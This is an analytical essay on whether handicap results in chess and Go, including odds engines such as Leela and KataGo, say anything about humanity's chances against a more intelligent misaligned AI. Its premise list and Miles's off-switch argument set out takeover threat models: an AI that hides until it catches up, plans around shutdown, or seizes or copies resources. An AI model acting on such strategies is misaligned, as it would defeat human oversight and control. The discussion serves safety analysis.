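# Do handicap results from games tell us who would win a contest between AI and humanity?

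## What is the handicap argument, and what would have to be true for it to work?

In many games a stronger player can give a weaker one a head start, or handicap, and a large enough handicap lets a beginner beat a master. In Go, the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before play begins. In chess, the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing, which is called giving "odds". A player who gives queen odds starts without a queen, and a player who gives rook odds starts with only one rook.

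Several writers on artificial intelligence have applied this idea to a future contest between humanity and a misaligned AI, which is a system whose aims conflict with those of the people it affects. They suppose that the AI is far more intelligent than any person. It would start with little besides its own software and the computers it ran on, while humanity would start with nearly all the world's other resources, including the power supply to those computers. The handicap argument is that these resources could outweigh the AI's greater intelligence, as extra pieces can outweigh greater skill in chess.

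### Odds, engines and Elo ratings

To weigh a handicap against a gap in skill, one needs a measure of skill. Chess players use the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player scores better than expected and falls when the player scores worse. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of points each player will take from the other, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If A has the rating Ra and B has the rating Rb, A's expected share is

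E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

When a player rated 1600 faces one rated 2000, the exponent is 400/400, or 1, so E is 1/(1 + 10), about 9%. Only the gap matters, so a player rated 2400 can expect the same 9% against one rated 2800. A gap of 800 points leaves the weaker player about 1%, and a gap of 1,200 leaves about 0.1%.

An engine is a program that plays a board game. The best chess engines play at about 3600, according to ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, while the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated around 2850. Under the formula, he would be expected to score a little over one point in a hundred games against them.

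### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do the full range of tasks people can) to an amateur at chess trying to beat a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The pseudonymous blogger titotal quoted him in a June 2023 essay, *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, and set out to find what it would take for an amateur to win.

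The amateur was titotal, with an estimated rating of about 1100. On the formula above, such a player has about 1 chance in 500 against a master at 2200 and 1 in 24,000 against Carlsen. The opponent was Stockfish 14, a leading engine with an estimated rating of 3549, which brings the figure down to 1 in 1.3 million. titotal thought the true chance lower still, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. Stockfish ran at the top level on the website Lichess, looking 22 moves deep with one second of calculation. (titotal also tried deeper and longer settings at queen odds, and still won easily.)

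| Handicap | titotal's extra material | Games, roughly | titotal's win rate | Rating that would do as well without a handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 10 | about 90% | about 3900 |
| Two bishops | 18% | 4 | about 50% | about 3550 |
| Rook | 14% | 50 | about 2% | about 2750 |

The material percentages use the conventional piece values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Not counting the king, a full side has 39 points, and a side without its queen has 30.

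How titotal won matters as much as how often. The plan at queen odds was to avoid gross blunders, leave nothing unprotected and trade pieces at every chance. Each even trade makes the lead proportionally larger. Once both sides have lost all their bishops and knights, a lead of 39 points to 30, or 30%, becomes 27 to 18, or 50%. Trades also simplify the game by leaving Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. Stockfish still won pawns and sometimes whole pieces through traps, but it never had enough left on the board to make up for the missing queen.

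Rook odds were much harder for titotal than two-bishop odds, although the handicap is only one point smaller. titotal lost about 20 games before the first draw and needed some 30 more for the first win. The extra rook sits in a corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal effectively played the opening on equal terms. By the time the rook could join in, Stockfish had usually erased most of titotal's lead. At knight odds, titotal lost every game.

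Skill also affects how much a handicap helps the player who receives it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is around the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. When Kaufman, rated about 2400, gave knight odds to students, he broke even against those rated around 1800, so the knight was worth about 600 points. He guesses that it is worth 50 among average eight-year-olds. Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so one extra piece has little effect on the result. For the same reason, titotal's father could play without a queen and beat titotal as a child, while Stockfish could not beat the adult titotal with that handicap.

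The samples are small. Nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and two wins in four are compatible with almost any rate. The online calculator that produced the figure of 1100 may be off, and the 2750 in the last row looks a little low, since the formula gives a rating closer to 2870 for a 2% score against Stockfish. The contrast between the queen games and the rook games holds despite these problems. A more serious problem is that Stockfish wasn't designed to give odds. One reviewer of the essay, on the page *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, judged that a later engine made for queen odds had "severely undermined" the main result.

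titotal was careful about what followed for AI. The experiment, by titotal's own account, reveals very little about what a "queen" would be in a fight with an AGI. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, because human generals have won battles while badly outnumbered. The real world also has secret information, far more possible strategies, new technology and betrayal, and titotal expects all of these to favour the more intelligent side. Against that, the imbalance could be enormous if people caught the AI early, with the world's militaries united against a system that still needed human electricity and human-run servers. "It's somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm", titotal wrote. The essay also raises the possibility that people would not fight alone, and that a less intelligent AI under human control might help them beat a more intelligent one.

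### The same argument without the games

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used arithmetic to make a similar point in the same year. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), is mostly about how soon AI might do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, but an appendix discusses AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat the best chess engine of 2017. They would bet their life savings that, if all the world's grandmasters worked together to choose one move a day, AlphaZero would win a hundred games before the grandmasters won one.

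They rate AlphaZero at about 3500 Elo and, following Kaufman, value a pawn at about 200 points. They estimate that removing AlphaZero's queen lowers its effective strength to about 1500, which implies that they count the queen as ten pawns (the conventional nine would give 1700). A grandmaster rated 2500 would then lead by 1,000 points and could expect more than 99% of the score. They conclude that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

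That is a calculation, and titotal's results suggest that its conversion from a queen to rating points is unreliable. If a queen were worth 2,000 points, queenless Stockfish would have played at about 1550, and a player rated 1100 should have scored 7%, but titotal scored about 90%. By the same formula, that score puts queenless Stockfish near 720, which makes the queen worth about 2,800 points. The result also fits poorly with Kaufman's observation, which implies that a weak player should gain less from a handicap than a strong one. The likely explanation is that Stockfish plays odds games badly. Either way, a missing queen has no fixed value in rating points, even within chess, and we cannot tell how much skill a handicap offsets without knowing who is playing and how they play.

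Erik Hoel goes further than the others in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He imagines a mind a hundred times smarter than a human at every problem people work on, then gives it only a king and pawns at chess. Hoel says he would beat it easily, though he describes himself as an unpractised player. In StarCraft, a computer game in which two players gather resources and build armies in real time, he supposes that great human players would probably win consistently if the AI had to start 30 seconds late. His last game is "Conquer the World", in which a lone agent must subdue every nation on Earth without dying. Hoel likens this to starting StarCraft with a single unit against an opponent whose bases cover the entire map. He calls it absurd to think that any lone entity could win such a war, however intelligent it was.

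Hoel played none of these games, and the examples are not equally credible. The chess example is credible enough. The StarCraft example is a guess about how much a small delay would hurt a player much better than any that exists. "Conquer the World" is hardly evidence, because it assumes what the argument has to establish, which is that a real AI would be alone against all of humanity.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

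These essays contain two different conclusions. The weak one is that for any gap in skill, some gap in resources is large enough to outweigh it. The strong one is that humanity's actual lead in resources is large enough to outweigh the intelligence of an AI that someone might realistically build.

Let s be the gap in skill, T(s) the smallest lead in resources that gives the less skilled side an even chance, and R humanity's lead in resources over the AI when the contest happens. The weak conclusion is that T(s) is finite for every s. The strong conclusion is that R is at least T(s). titotal's games suggest that T is about two bishops for a gap of about 2,450 Elo points, against an opponent that handles odds no better than Stockfish 14. They don't provide a value for T outside chess, or a unit for measuring it there.

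The weak conclusion is enough to refute the claim that the smarter side always wins, because that claim covers every case and one counterexample disproves it. A player with only a king cannot give checkmate, however skilled, and a brilliant program can do nothing on a computer without power. Engines that play better at odds raise T, so a particular handicap may no longer be enough, but they don't remove the threshold. A second reviewer of titotal's essay found this too plain to need an experiment: "Obviously you can beat something much smarter than you" if you have more options for action than it does. That is fair, but titotal was writing against people who found the opposite obvious, and the essay's stated aim was only to explain why a victory of brain over brawn is not a foregone conclusion.

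Miles's reasoning holds up better against this than his slogan does. On a 2021 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *AI Safety and Solutions*, he said that he was guaranteed to lose at Go to DeepMind's Go program, but that he would lose only a game of Go. The program can act only on the board, so if it misbehaves, its makers can switch it off and change it, and it cannot stop them. Miles argued that a general system acts in the same world as its makers, so it can reason about the off switch and plan around it. A chess player who is a queen down cannot stop the opponent by acting outside the game. This objection counts against the strong conclusion but not the weak one.

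Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in their chess passage, need only the weak conclusion. Hoel asserts the strong one. titotal stands in between, and holds that humanity's lead might be large enough if people discover the AI early. To get from the chess results to the strong conclusion, something like the following has to hold:

1. A large enough lead in resources outweighs a given gap in skill.
2. The lead required is one that humanity could have, even against an opponent that is good at playing from behind.
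3. The real contest is enough like a game with fixed rules that greater intelligence cannot find a move which makes the resources irrelevant, and does not gain so much over a long struggle that no realistic lead would cover it.
4. The contest happens at a time and in a place where humanity's lead counts. The AI cannot stay hidden until it has caught up, or fight only where people are weak.
5. People act together closely enough, and understand the contest well enough, to use what they have.
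6. The resources stay on humanity's side, so that the AI does not destroy, copy, buy or receive them faster than people can make use of them.
7. The lead is enough for the outcome that humanity needs, which may be harder or easier to reach than the outcome the AI needs.

From these it follows that humanity could expect to beat a much more intelligent misaligned AI.

Chess directly supports the first premise and gives some evidence for the second. The rules of chess guarantee nearly all the others, which is easy to overlook. The player with the extra queen knows that a game is being played and is one person, not two who distrust each other, and the queen cannot change sides. Two of the later premises do come up in chess, however. In titotal's experience, the rook in the corner came into play too late, and Kaufman's eight-year-olds have resources that they don't know how to use.

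The premises on the list do not all have to hold, because R is a quantity and a very large lead can make up for some failures. Half of humanity's resources might be enough if people were divided. A lead that an AI had already begun to reduce might also be enough. A false premise would not prove that the AI wins, but the chess results would no longer support the conclusion, which would then need other evidence.

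### What makes an argument by analogy good

The handicap argument reasons from chess, which people know well, to a conflict with an AI, which nobody has seen. Philosophers have thought about when such a step is legitimate. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), chess is the source domain and the conflict is the target domain. Whether a result from chess also holds in the conflict is the question of transfer.

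Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge the analogy between chess and war, because many of them have no bearing on the conclusion. Both have two sides, losses, plans and a winner, but unlike war, chess has turns, a small board and no secrets. The encyclopedia gives an example of an irrelevant similarity. "Has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical form as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do the same.

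The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions instead. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source domain between the features the two domains share and the further feature the argument attributes to the target domain. The second, potential for generalization, requires some reason to believe that a similar connection is possible in the target domain, and no critical difference that would break it. For example, suppose someone knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guesses that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha advises checking whether every fact used in the proof about rectangles has a counterpart in three dimensions, and ignoring other differences between rectangles and boxes.

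An analogy has to be stronger to show that an idea is probable than to show only that it deserves to be taken seriously. titotal makes the modest claim that the more intelligent side's victory is not obvious, which requires only a weak analogy with chess. The analogy would have to be much stronger to support a claim that humanity would probably win.

Applied to chess odds, Bartha's method starts with the reason extra material beats extra skill in chess, which titotal's games at queen odds illustrate. The player who is ahead trades pieces evenly, each trade makes the lead proportionally larger, and the opponent runs out of the means to set traps. This plan depends on particular features of chess. Captured pieces never return or join the other side. Neither player gets new pieces, except when a pawn reaches the far end of the board. Both players can see the whole position, so the one who is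 ahead knows it and knows what to trade. The opponent cannot leave the board, put off the game or add a new kind of move.

A difference between chess and a real conflict damages the handicap argument if it makes one of those facts false. For instance, if an AI could replace a lost data centre faster than people could replace a lost power station, swapping one for the other would shrink humanity's lead, and the plan that won titotal's games would lose the war.

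## How large a handicap can the best programs now give to people?

Titotal's opponent, Stockfish 14, was not designed to give odds, but volunteers have since built programs solely for that purpose. Their results test the second premise of the handicap argument, that people could have a large enough lead even against an opponent that is good at playing from behind.

Most of the games were fast. In a game with a time limit of 3+2, each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with each move. Games like this are called blitz. Bullet games give each player about one minute, rapid games about fifteen, and classical games an hour or more. The programs usually moved within a second or two whatever the limit, so a slower game gave extra thinking time only to the human. Most of the games took place on Lichess, where blitz ratings run a few hundred points higher than those of FIDE, the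 international chess federation.

### From Komodo to Leela

In 2020 the engine Komodo gave knight odds to the grandmaster David Smerdon in a six-game match. Smerdon lost the first game after a blunder, then won the other five. In 2008 Rybka, a leading engine of the 2000s, lost all four games at the same odds to John Meyer, a FIDE Master (the title two steps below grandmaster).

Leela Chess Zero is a free engine built around a neural network. In March 2024 a version with an ordinary network gave knight odds to the grandmaster David Navara, who won six games, lost two and drew two. That December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played a version whose network had been specially trained for odds games. Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). This is about the closest the record comes to a controlled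 comparison, and the new network seems to have made most of the difference. All six of Liang's losses came in the ten games at 3+2, and he was unbeaten in the four slower games.

Alex Lenderman, a grandmaster rated about 2500, had more time but did no better. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela won 14, drew two and lost two of their 18 knight-odds games, played with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. Lenderman reportedly started playing too fast after ten games.

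### Blitz against the best

In January 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost to Leela 8.5–0.5 at knight odds and a time limit of 3+2. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players alive, played under the same conditions in May. He won the first game, drew two and lost thirteen, losing the match 14–2. That was a good result by the standards of his peers. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman (2025) reports that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% against the same version of Leela in 80 earlier games, without a win.

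Kaufman, the grandmaster whose estimates of a knight's value were given earlier, runs the odds programs on his home computers and tunes their settings. After the knight match, he suggested that rook odds would be about right for Nakamura in blitz. Nakamura lost that match 9.5–4.5 about eight weeks later, with two wins, five draws and seven losses, even though he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman (2025) wrote in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the bigger handicap to help him more. Nakamura had also played a bullet match at full queen odds, which ended in a tie.

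Queen for knight, in which Leela starts without its queen and the human without one knight, is a handicap between rook odds and full queen odds. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. Entrants needed a Lichess blitz rating of at least 2500. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the results. With three minutes per player and no added time (3+0), Leela took more than 86% of the points in the first 300 games against the strongest entrants, so Kaufman added one second per move (3+1). Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and over 70 moves the extra second raises a player's thinking time from about 2.6 to 3.6 seconds a move. International Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower limit, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, came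 out ahead. He scored 20–14 after a losing first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and no other player came close to outscoring Leela.

Kaufman put Leela's performance rating in the 3+1 games at about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale and 2860 on Lichess's. (A performance rating is the rating that a player's results in a set of games imply.) In the next challenge, which opened on 21 March 2026, Leela instead started without its two knights. Kaufman expected that someone of Xiong's standard would probably win this prize too.

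### Classical games

People do much better with time to think. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, who had advised IBM on the computer Deep Blue before it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played Leela at knight odds. Benjamin was rated 2473, and the match was eight games, with 60 minutes for each player plus 30 seconds a move. He won 4.5–3.5, winning the first two games, losing one and drawing five, according to a tally quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). After the first three games, the operators let Leela examine 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000, which took about a second and a half. Leela won the remaining five games 3–2 on points, but five games are far too few to show that the extra search improved its results.

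The largest classical test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Uri Blass organised it, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes it. Nineteen people played in one club for prize money, each with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Supervision made cheating much harder than it is online. Leela ran on home hardware and played up to twelve games at once, at blitz speed.

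In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so its performance rating was 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE Master. Against the titled players alone, its performance rating was 2417. Kaufman attributes the higher figure to the fact that Leela often repeats moves and accepts a draw when an opening goes badly, and weaker players are glad to take the draw while stronger ones refuse it.

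The human winners had to play very well. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score by comparing their moves with Stockfish's evaluations, and no one in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with a score below 97%. Some players lost with scores of 90 to 92%. Few of the losses came from obvious blunders. Leela kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage until a serious mistake by the human made the game close, and smaller mistakes then usually decided it. The five winners simplified into winning endgames, which was also titotal's method.

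Results from smaller samples on the same day were mixed. Leela won both of its knight-odds games, one of them against the top-rated player in the field. When it gave two knights, it scored only 50%, with one win, three draws and one loss, and three of those five games were against children aged 12 or 13.

### What would be a fair match?

Kaufman has estimated the rating a person would need to score 50% at each handicap. The classical figures come from his Jerusalem report. The blitz figures are for 5+3 games as of March 2025, except the queen-for-knight figure, which dates from March 2026 and covers a mixture of 3+2 and 5+3 games.

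| Handicap | Blitz (Lichess blitz rating) | Classical (FIDE rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3200 | 2600 |
| Rook | 3050 | 2400 |
| Queen for knight | 2800 | no estimate |
| Two knights | no estimate | 2000 |
| Queen | 2550 | no estimate |

When Kaufman made the first of these estimates, Magnus Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating was 3131, so by the table even Carlsen would lose a 5+3 match at knight odds. But Blass wrote in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* (October 2025) that Leela would still lose a classical match at knight odds to the world's top players, and Kaufman's figure of 2600 implies the same.

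The figures in the classical column are based on little evidence. The one for knight odds relies mainly on two games in Jerusalem and a lost match against Benjamin, and the one for two knights is Kaufman's guess at how established adults would have done in place of the children. The figure for rook odds is based on 31 games, but sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 2220 to 2460.

### The 1500 prediction and the clock

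Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that an engine playing without its queen would be rated about 1500. In blitz, Leela plays far above that level without its queen. In March 2025, Kaufman thought that at 5+3 a typical International Master, rated 2400, should beat the queen-odds program and a typical FIDE Master, rated 2300, should lose to it. The break-even point would then be about 2350, or 850 points above the prediction.

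Most of the difference probably comes from the time control. Kaufman compared Leela's two records at rook odds. In 59 games against top-50 grandmasters, mostly at 3+2, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. Its performance rating in the classical games in Jerusalem was 2321. Long thinking time therefore helped the human side by nearly 600 points, somewhat more than the roughly 500 that Kaufman gives as the usual estimate for chess without odds.

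Subtracting 600 from 2350 leaves 1750. By this estimate, the clock accounts for about 70% of the gap, leaving 250 points to be explained by improvements in the programs and errors in the original calculation. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in Jerusalem received queen odds. Subtracting 600 points is also probably too much, because 5+3 is already slower than 3+2. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that, at 78, he usually loses to the queen-odds program in blitz and usually beats it in rapid, which is consistent with people doing better when they have more time.

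The prediction was reasonable for its time. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the first queen-odds version at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not foresee how much better engines would get at playing without a queen.

### How far to trust the results

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, does not think fast games prove anything. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that it is "way too easy to make dumb errors of blindness" in them and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman replied that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. Kaufman accepted that a rating earned at 3+1 would be several hundred points lower at long limits. Whittington is right that the blitz results are weak evidence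 of what people can do when they have time to think, but they do show what happens when people have to decide quickly against an opponent that doesn't tire. Some of the classical evidence he wanted comes from Jerusalem.

By December 2025 the odds programs had played more than a million games on Lichess, but that total is misleading. Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts the games of the version that gives up two or more pieces by time limit, the human's rating and handicap, from two knights up to a queen and both rooks. Many of the resulting groups held too few games to support a firm conclusion, and one spike in the data came from a single user who had played more than a thousand games.

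Gillen also won more often than the graphs suggested. He thinks this is partly because people who begin to win consistently get bored and stop, or move on to harder odds, while those who lose stay interested. He also thinks people copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than they do against each other. Another player added that people resign sooner because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. All three effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings, and Gillen guessed that the total is a couple of hundred points.

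The matches against named grandmasters avoid some of these problems but have others. Nakamura talked to an audience while he played. He had planned three games at knight odds and kept playing only because he wanted a second win, which he didn't get. In Jerusalem, 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. If these players were underrated, Leela's true performance was better than 2321.

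Practice helps people too. Xiong said that many earlier bullet games against the queen-odds program had prepared him for the challenge. A player with a blitz rating of about 2470 told Gillen that they lost their first few games at queen odds and got above 50% only after about 70 games. Blass expects that if the best players ever scored only 50% in classical games at some handicap, they would learn from it and do better in a rematch. Many of the recorded scores therefore come from people who already knew how the program played, and they would presumably have done worse in a first meeting.

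### Handicap stones in Go

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world number one at Go, played three very slow games in Seoul against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. KataGo gave him a handicap of two stones. Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. He had five hours a game and KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that most people in the Go world had expected KataGo to win the match and would have counted a single win for Shin as a success. The Korean journalist 천 (2026) noted in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin was the first player to beat KataGo in an official game.

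A two-stone handicap is worth about 17 points at the start, and Shin tried to protect that lead. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes how, in the second game, he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. The newspaper observed that when a program starts a fight, it has almost certainly worked out the continuation, so even the best humans have to avoid fighting to keep their lead. The rules also helped Shin, because KataGo had to stop calculating while he was thinking.

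At faster time limits, two stones are usually not enough. The Chinese program FineArt gives two stones to any professional who challenges it online and wins about 90% of those games at a minute a move, according to Lantz in *go lives*. A contributor to the forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* recalls that Yoonyoung lost every game of a video series against KataGo despite taking three stones. Going by games played in 2024, a forum member in *Code Name* expected another event between professionals and programs to start with a handicap of three or four stones. Two stones may be roughly fair for the best player in the world with five hours to think, though three games are too few to be sure.

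### A limit that moves

The handicap that a strong chess player needs against the best engines has grown quickly, even though the rules have not changed. Around 2015, by Kaufman's account, the best engine was about level with ordinary grandmasters in blitz when it gave them a knight. In classical play it could barely give a knight to a player rated 2100. That rating has since risen to 2600, and in blitz an ordinary grandmaster now loses even when the engine starts without its queen and the grandmaster without a knight. Kaufman values a knight at three pawns and a queen at eight in the starting position, so the blitz handicap has gone from about three pawns to at least five. He expects further progress, and Leela's developers think it will one day beat top players in classical games at rook odds. Blass doubts this and guesses that the limit is between two pawns and a knight.

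An estimate made in 2020 of how much extra material people need to beat an engine would have been too low, and an estimate made today could be too. But people have always been able to win with a large enough handicap. One of Gillen's readers, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela when it played without both bishops and both knights. The reader needed about nine attempts and 40 minutes, and won by keeping pieces protected and trading them whenever possible.

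## Why is the same handicap worth so much more in some games than in others?

titotal, rated about 1100, won nine games in ten against Stockfish without its queen. By Kaufman's estimate, a player rated 2300 would lose a blitz match to Leela without its queen. Both programs are far stronger than any person at ordinary chess, and faster games explain only part of the difference. The rest comes from how each program chooses its moves when it is behind, and from how well the person uses the extra queen.

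### Why an ordinary engine plays odds games badly

An ordinary engine looks for the move that leaves it best placed after the strongest possible reply. Say it is a queen down and has two moves to choose from (the numbers here are invented). The quiet move gives it a 5% chance of saving the game. The other move sets a trap, which leaves it a 2% chance if the opponent finds the one good reply and a 50% chance if the opponent misses it. The engine compares 5% with 2% and plays the quiet move. But if this opponent misses such replies 40% of the time, the trap gives the engine a 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 50% chance, or about 21%.

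Opponent modelling means choosing moves based on what a particular opponent is likely to do, rather than what a perfect opponent would do. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but also gains nothing against an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper beats that opponent, but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. The article shows Leela, in odds games, retreating a knight to a worse square just to avoid a trade, and choosing pawn structures that few people have ever played.

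Strong human players give odds in much the same way. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game. He complicated the position, refused trades and let his opponents run short of time. Kaufman estimated in 2024 that Carlsen, playing Black without a queen, would have an even rapid game against someone rated 1400. Stockfish is about 700 points stronger than Carlsen on equal terms, yet it did far worse than an even score against titotal, who is rated 1100. The comparison is rough, because the rating scales and time limits differ.

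Developers also tune ordinary engines on games between strong players, in which neither side starts without a queen, so the engines aren't tuned to play at odds. According to a reader's reply to the essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, Stockfish's developers accept a change only after testing it in games that the program plays against itself. An improvement that helps only in rare positions is therefore seldom worth the added complexity, and the same would be true of a trick that works only against weak players with an extra queen.

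### Contempt, odds networks and search-contempt

Leela's developers found three remedies. The first, added in July 2023, was a setting called contempt. Leela's neural network gives each position three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. Contempt adjusts these for the difference in rating between the players, so that a tense position, where the stronger player usually comes out ahead, scores better than a quiet one. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, imagines telling Leela that its opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the openings that give the best winning chances. For knight odds, the Leela Chess Zero developers (Lc0, 2023) suggested treating Leela as a 2700 player with an advantage of 250 points.

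The contempt setting changed how Leela scored positions but not which moves the network proposed. It had its full effect only when the search covered at least 10,000 positions a move. It also didn't teach the network anything about unusual positions. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that when Leela started without its bishops, the network seemed to evaluate the board as though they were still there, and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence creates.

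According to Leela Chess Zero, the developers then adapted an existing network to odds play by training it further on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play. These games included both the unusual positions and the kinds of reply that people make. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that the odds networks needed only about 200,000 games, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million to learn chess. The new network found reasonable moves after examining fewer positions, and it played much better when several pieces were missing.

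Searching for too long, however, undid the benefit. Programs like Leela build a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. At each step the search follows the move that has looked best so far for the side to play, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The longer it runs, the more of its effort goes to the opponent's best replies. The program then plays increasingly as if it faced a nearly perfect opponent instead of a fallible human, and returns to the quiet moves of an ordinary engine. Joshi reports that ordinary search stopped helping beyond about 800 positions a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. The limit is lowest for the biggest handicap, probably because a program that is further behind depends more on its opponent's mistakes.

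Joshi's remedy, search-contempt, models an opponent who can make mistakes. In positions where the opponent is to move, the search runs normally for a fixed number of visits, N. After that, it picks each reply a with probability n(a)/N, where n(a) is the number of those N visits that went to a. In positions where the program is to move, the search runs normally throughout.

Suppose N is ten, and seven visits have gone to a natural reply that falls into a trap and three to the reply that avoids it. An ordinary search would find that the second reply is better and send nearly all its later visits there. Search-contempt keeps sending 70% of them to the natural reply, which gives it enough visits to find how to punish that reply.

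Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Three search sizes are too few to show exactly where ordinary search peaks, but the fall at 20,000 is clear. If these win rates are shares of the points, the rise from 35% to 82% is a gain of about 370 Elo points. Against people on Lichess, the odds programs gained only about 150 points. The difference may arise because the frozen replies, which come from Leela's own early assessments of a position, predict the test opponent's mistakes better than they predict people's. Joshi doesn't identify that opponent.

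### KataGo's unequal training

David Wu, who developed the Go program KataGo, took a different approach in 2020. Writing as lightvector in *KataGo new run*, he explained that in a small share of KataGo's training games against itself, one side searched more than the other, sometimes up to eight times as much, and started at a disadvantage to compensate. An extra input indicated which side the network was playing. The side with more search learned to make the game messy, while the side with less learned to play solidly and limit trouble. The new version no longer began handicap games by invading all four corners. Wu guessed that those invasions settle the position too quickly and make the game too easy for a weaker opponent.

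Both sides used the same network, which limited what it could learn. If the stronger side found a trick that relied on a quirk in the weaker side's play, the weaker side would soon learn to avoid it. The network was left with a general preference for positions in which a player who sees less far ahead makes mistakes. Leela's odds network trained against an imitation of people instead, so it could learn to exploit specifically human habits.

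KataGo's method should therefore work better against an unfamiliar opponent, and Leela's against people. An AI could use both methods. It could look for situations too complicated for people to follow and, if it had trained on enough records of human behaviour, predict which mistakes they would make.

### What extra pieces are worth to the player who has them

The value of a handicap also depends on the player who receives it, because extra material helps only a player who knows how to use it. Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points near master level and about 50 among eight-year-olds, with a steady decline in between. A knight probably makes up for a gap of 400 points when the stronger player is rated 1800, 300 points when that player is rated 1400, and 200 points when that player is rated 1100.

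In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (2022), Hintze ran Stockfish 11 against itself in 420 versions, which combined 20 search depths with 21 choices of missing pieces, including none. Missing pieces lowered the shallow versions' ratings more than the deep versions', the opposite of what Kaufman's pattern would suggest. Hintze thinks this is partly because the deep versions draw more often.

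The two findings may not conflict. Even the shallowest version had an estimated rating of 1614, well above a beginner's. It searched badly, but it used the same rules for valuing pieces as the deepest version, so a low rating is only a rough sign that a player will waste an extra piece.

Whether humanity is more like the master or the eight-year-old probably depends on the resource. Cutting the power to a data centre takes little skill, but working out which data centre to cut off, or noticing a reason to, takes much more. Governments and armies have long experience of using their resources against other people, but none of fighting a much more intelligent AI.

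In that respect they are like good chess players facing an odds program for the first time. Some of these players lost repeatedly before they learned how to win. They could start a new game after each loss, which humanity might not be able to do.

### Weak programs that beat strong ones

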